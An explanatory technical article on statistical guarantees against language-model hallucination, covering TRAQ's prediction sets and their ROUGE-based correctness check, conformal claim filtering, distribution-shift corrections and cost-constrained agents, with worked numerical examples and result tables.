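*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers detect hallucinations, includes examples that show how TRAQ's rule could accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The study used ROUGE-L, a related measure that also considers word order, with the same cutoff of 0.3. In one example, a model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so ROUGE-1 gives 0.5, and TRAQ's rule would accept the wrong answer. In another, the reference was "1813", and the model correctly said in a 12-word sentence that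 Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* came out that year. The standard ROUGE-1 formula gives about 0.15, so the rule would reject the answer. TRAQ asks the model for short answers, which should make it less common for the rule to reject correct ones.

For the study, people also checked 200 answers on which ROUGE-L and a language model judge disagreed, and they sided with the language model far more often. Because the sample contained only disputed cases, it does not show how often ROUGE-L is wrong overall. The two methods gave similar results in some tests and very different ones in others. One model's accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.7% by ROUGE-L and 69.4% by the language model, while another model's accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the language model.

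Word overlap can cause errors in the clusters too. One of GPT-3.5's responses in the TRAQ experiments was "The Great Lakes do not meet the ocean." Without "do not", the sentence means the opposite, but the two versions have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86, above the 0.7 needed to put them in one cluster.

Quach and colleagues prove that a guarantee based on an automatic judge carries over to true correctness if the judge never accepts wrong answers, even if it rejects some right ones. For TriviaQA they required an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring articles, capital letters and punctuation, which comes close to meeting this condition. TRAQ's ROUGE-1 cutoff of 0.3 does not, because it accepts wrong answers like "23 episodes". TRAQ's measured coverage is therefore how often its sets contain an answer that shares enough words with the reference. The sets could contain a right answer more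 or less often than that.

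## What the guarantees do and do not promise about hallucination and error

Li and colleagues describe TRAQ as "effective at avoiding hallucinations" and say that it guarantees correctness. It guarantees correctness only in the sense that the set of answers it returns contains a right one. It does not guarantee that the single answer a user relies on is right, or that the output includes nothing false.

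### One right answer among nine

For GPT-3.5 on biomedical questions, TRAQ's sets held about nine answers each at 90% coverage. Suppose 100 questions have one right answer each and every set holds exactly nine answers. At 90% coverage, 90 sets contain the right answer and count as successes, even though the other eight answers in each are wrong. Across all 100 sets, 810 of the 900 answers are wrong. A user who picked one answer at random from each set would be right about ten times in 100.

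The guarantee also does not cover the model's top-ranked answer. Calibration changes how many other answers appear beside it, but not how often it is right. The 90% applies to all sets together, not separately to sets with only one answer. If 40 of the 100 questions had single-answer sets and all ten misses fell among them, only 75% of those single answers would be right. Guaranteeing the accuracy of single answers requires a different method, such as the system by Jeong and colleagues that shows one program or abstains.

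Still, Li and colleagues' claim is defensible if the user reads the output as a list of possibilities. "The answer is one of these nine" can be true when eight of the nine are false, and a system that presents its answers this way does not assert any of them with confidence. The user can also see from the size of the set that the model is unsure. Such a list is most useful to a person or program that can check the candidates. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that notifies a doctor when the set includes a problematic diagnosis. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, while a missed diagnosis could do far more harm. But many people ask a language model because they cannot check the answer. The same paper, which Bastani co-wrote, warns in its ethics statement that users "may overly trust the prediction sets" if they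 do not understand the limitations.

### Removing claims until the rest is true

Lists of alternatives also work poorly for longer texts, such as a biography with a dozen facts. Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) instead shows how to guarantee that a single text contains nothing false, with a probability the user chooses.

In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim gets a score based on how many of them support it. The method deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text. To set the threshold, Mohri and Hashimoto find the lowest value that would leave only true claims in each calibration answer, then apply the marginal rule to these values.

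This is still a prediction set, though the user doesn't see it as a list. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents the set of all more specific statements that imply it, including the one that names the right farm. Removing detail enlarges this set, just as enlarging a hole in a partial program enlarges the set of programs that could complete it.

Mohri and Hashimoto report that they can guarantee correctness at rates of 80–90% while keeping most of the original text. The amount they have to remove depends on the task. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points, from around 75%. For math problems, removing only a tenth produced a similar gain.

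GPT-4's biography of the Japanese actor Katsunosuke Hori gave a date of birth and a list of roles, including the Japanese voice of Gandalf. The filtered version described him only as an actor and voice actor known for anime and video games. For one Colombian athlete, filtering removed every claim, and the output was just a recommendation to use a search engine. This counts as a success because the output contains no false claims, so a text can meet the guarantee without answering the question.

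Mohri and Hashimoto checked every claim by hand, so their experiments were small, with 50 examples per task and half of those used for calibration. With 25 calibration examples and ε = 0.2, the marginal rule permits four misses. The measured rate varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because the test halves were equally small. A PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 would permit only one miss, so it would require a stricter threshold and remove more text.

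### Where an average hides failures

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their rate is an average and may differ significantly for one subject or user. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this on 8,516 short biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote about people with Wikipedia pages. They permitted up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter limit would have removed too much. With a single threshold for everyone, the filtered biographies were less reliable for people whose pages had few views. The least-viewed group made up 1.5% of the biographies, so the filter could fail on every one of them and lower the overall rate by just 1.5 points.

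Cherian and colleagues replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. If the features are group labels, such as the topic, the target rate holds within each group. For groups that do not overlap, this amounts to calibrating each on its own examples. In the biographies, the new filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The rate is still an average within each group, and someone must choose the groups in advance.

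They also let the guaranteed rate vary between questions. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, it gave a four-sentence answer. Meeting a 90% guarantee meant removing nearly all of it, but a 63% guarantee let them keep nearly all of it. Their method uses separate data to predict what rate it can guarantee for each question while keeping at least 70% of the claims. It then calibrates these rates, so that among answers with a guaranteed rate between 70% and 80%, the share free of false claims is also in that range.

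On medical questions, the guaranteed probability that an answer contained no false claims ranged from 50% to 85%. Patients would get readable answers, but each could have up to a 50% chance of containing a false claim. Better scores reduce this conflict between readability and reliability. By combining four ways of scoring claims, Cherian and colleagues raised the average share of claims kept under a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%. These medical tests counted a claim as false if GPT-3.5 found no support for it in a reference answer, and language models had written some of the reference answers.

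### When users, topics or models change

All these guarantees require new questions to resemble the calibration questions. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2023) concede that the guarantees fail when the data change, "precisely when reliable uncertainty quantification can be most useful". Bastani and his co-authors have developed corrections for two kinds of change.

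Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Park and colleagues' 2021 paper corrects for this by discarding some of the calibration examples so that the rest match the new mix. It keeps each example with probability w(x)/b, where w(x) is the ratio of the input's new frequency to its old one and b is the largest such ratio.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 calibration questions are general and 200 are medical, but half of all new questions are medical. The ratio of new share to calibration share is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for medical questions and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for general ones. The method keeps all 200 medical questions and a random quarter of the general ones, which leaves 400 questions in the new proportions. The binomial rule then applies to these 400 as usual.

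In practice the ratios are unknown, so Park and colleagues estimate a range for each one from unlabelled examples of old and new inputs. They assume the least favorable values, with a high ratio for every miss and a low one for every hit. They tested this with ε = 0.1 on pictures in six styles with 345 possible labels. The calibration pictures came from all six styles, and the new pictures came from only one.

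| New pictures | Misses, standard sets | Labels per set | Misses, corrected sets | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 6.9% | 5.9 | 6.7% | 6.1 |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 15.4 | 7.6% | 52.8 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |

The correction brought the miss rate below 10% in every case. But the classifier's top label was wrong for 71% of the infographics, so their corrected sets contained well over half of all labels.

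The correction works only if the right answers do not change, which rules out questions such as who currently holds an office. The calibration set must also include some examples of every kind of new input, because otherwise the ratio has no upper limit. The user needs a sample of the new inputs, but not their answers. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that some knowledge of the shift is necessary, because PAC prediction sets that must allow for a completely unknown covariate shift are uninformative.

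Label shift is the opposite case, in which some answers become more common but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. During a pandemic, for example, more patients have the disease but their symptoms do not change. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it now flags 42% of all patients, the share p who are sick must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.42, so p is 40%. If 10% were sick in the calibration data, sick patients now need four times their old weight.

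Si and colleagues solve the same kind of equation for many labels at once and carry the uncertainty in each estimate through the calculation. They assume that no new labels appear and that the classifier's errors differ enough between labels for the equations to have a single solution. Both papers test classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A language model's free-form answers do not come from a fixed list, so the label-shift method does not apply directly to systems like TRAQ.

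A new model version changes the scores even if the questions stay the same, and reweighting the old results does not fix that. The user can run the calibration questions through the new model and reset the threshold, since the correct answers are already known.

### When no sample is right

A threshold cannot add an answer that the model never produced. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, deal with this by adding a label, "Everything Else", for all the answers the model did not give. A set with this label always covers the right answer but gives the user almost no information.

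The "Everything Else" label makes any coverage level possible. If the samples include a right answer for 70% of questions and the user wants 90% coverage, at least 20% of all sets must include the label. The real figure will be higher because the system cannot identify which questions need it.

To decide whether to keep sampling, Noorani and colleagues estimate the missing mass, the probability that the right answer is not yet among the samples. They use the Good–Turing method, which in its basic form divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. In the earlier example of 30 responses about Australia's capital, only Perth appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 1/30, or about 3%. The system keeps sampling as long as another response would reduce the missing mass enough to justify generating it.

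The estimated missing mass can be badly wrong for a single question. If a model gives the same false answer 30 times, the estimate is zero even though the right answer is missing. Noorani and colleagues derive their rules for an ideal model whose responses follow the true distribution of answers. For real models, they calibrate on questions with known answers, so such cases make the method use "Everything Else" more often but don't break the guarantee.

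Azizi uses a classifier to predict, before the model answers a question, whether the reference answer will be among its responses. Calibration uses only the questions that pass this filter. If a share ρ of them have no matching response, coverage on the questions that pass is guaranteed to be at least 1 − ε − ρ but cannot exceed 1 − ρ. In tests with open-weight models, average coverage was 74% on the questions that passed and 65% on all questions. Coverage did not reach 90% because the classifier let through too many questions with no matching response.

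### Agents that take several steps

An agent that works in several steps has more chances to go wrong. If each of ten steps had its own guarantee, the union bound would allow an error level of only 1% per step for 90% coverage overall. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025), another paper that Bastani co-wrote, avoids this by calibrating the final set of answers instead of each step.

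Their agent answers questions with a small Llama model and the more expensive GPT-4o. In each round, Llama reasons and gives an answer, and GPT-4o evaluates it and gives its own short answer. A small neural network then rates three actions: accept Llama's answer, accept GPT-4o's, or go to another round. The agent takes every action whose rating reaches a threshold, so it can accept an answer and also continue. It runs for at most four rounds, so the set of accepted answers can hold up to eight.

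Si and colleagues train the network to keep costs low while meeting the coverage target, and adjust the threshold during training. They then set the final threshold on 200 held-out questions with ordinary conformal prediction, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the training went. With Y for the right answer, C for the set, and R for all the answers that the four rounds could produce, they guarantee:

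P[ Y ∈ C or Y ∉ R ] ≥ 1 − ε

A question therefore counts as covered if neither model would get it right in any round. If that were true of 15% of questions, 90% coverage in this sense would guarantee a right answer in the set for only 75% of all questions.

The table shows the results for 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, with Llama-2-7B and ε = 0.1.

| Method | Cost in cents | Coverage | Answers per set |
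|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' method | 6.6 | 90.2% | 2.35 |
| Same network, trained without the threshold | 7.5 | 89.7% | 2.38 |
| Fixed uncertainty thresholds | 9.2 | 92.3% | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o alone | 827 | 90.8% | 2.39 |

Si and colleagues report savings of up to 30% compared with other methods that try to limit costs. Here, their method cost less than the fixed thresholds but had lower coverage and larger sets. The costs include only API fees and treat running Llama as free. The coverage column also combines sets that contain the right answer with questions that no round could solve, so it does not show how often a user would find the right answer.

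The method works because the agent can follow several branches and return all the results. An agent that deletes files or makes payments cannot do this, because it has to choose one action and may be unable to undo it. A guarantee that one of the possible actions was right would be little help if the agent had already taken a different one.

### Guaranteed and measured rates

Tests can also measure how often a model makes things up. The independent firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses, instead of responding that it does not know, when it cannot answer a question correctly.

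This is different from the share of a model's answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest. It gives 120 false answers, about 13% of all its answers. Another model that answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gives 60 false answers, also about 13%.

Such figures describe how a model did on one test. They do not guarantee how it will do on the next user's questions, which may be easier, harder or on other subjects. To turn a measured rate into a guarantee, a user needs a random sample of the questions the system will face. Suppose a hospital draws 100 questions at random from those its staff ask, and the model gets four wrong. If the true error rate were 10% or more, a sample of this size would contain four or fewer errors at most 2.4% of the time, as in the earlier worked example. The hospital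 can therefore be confident that the rate is below 10%, as long as neither the questions nor the model changes.

If the model had got 20 wrong, the hospital could only have accepted that error rate or looked for a better model. With prediction sets, it could choose an error rate of 10% in advance and use calibration to enlarge the sets until they met it, provided that the right answers were among the model's responses.
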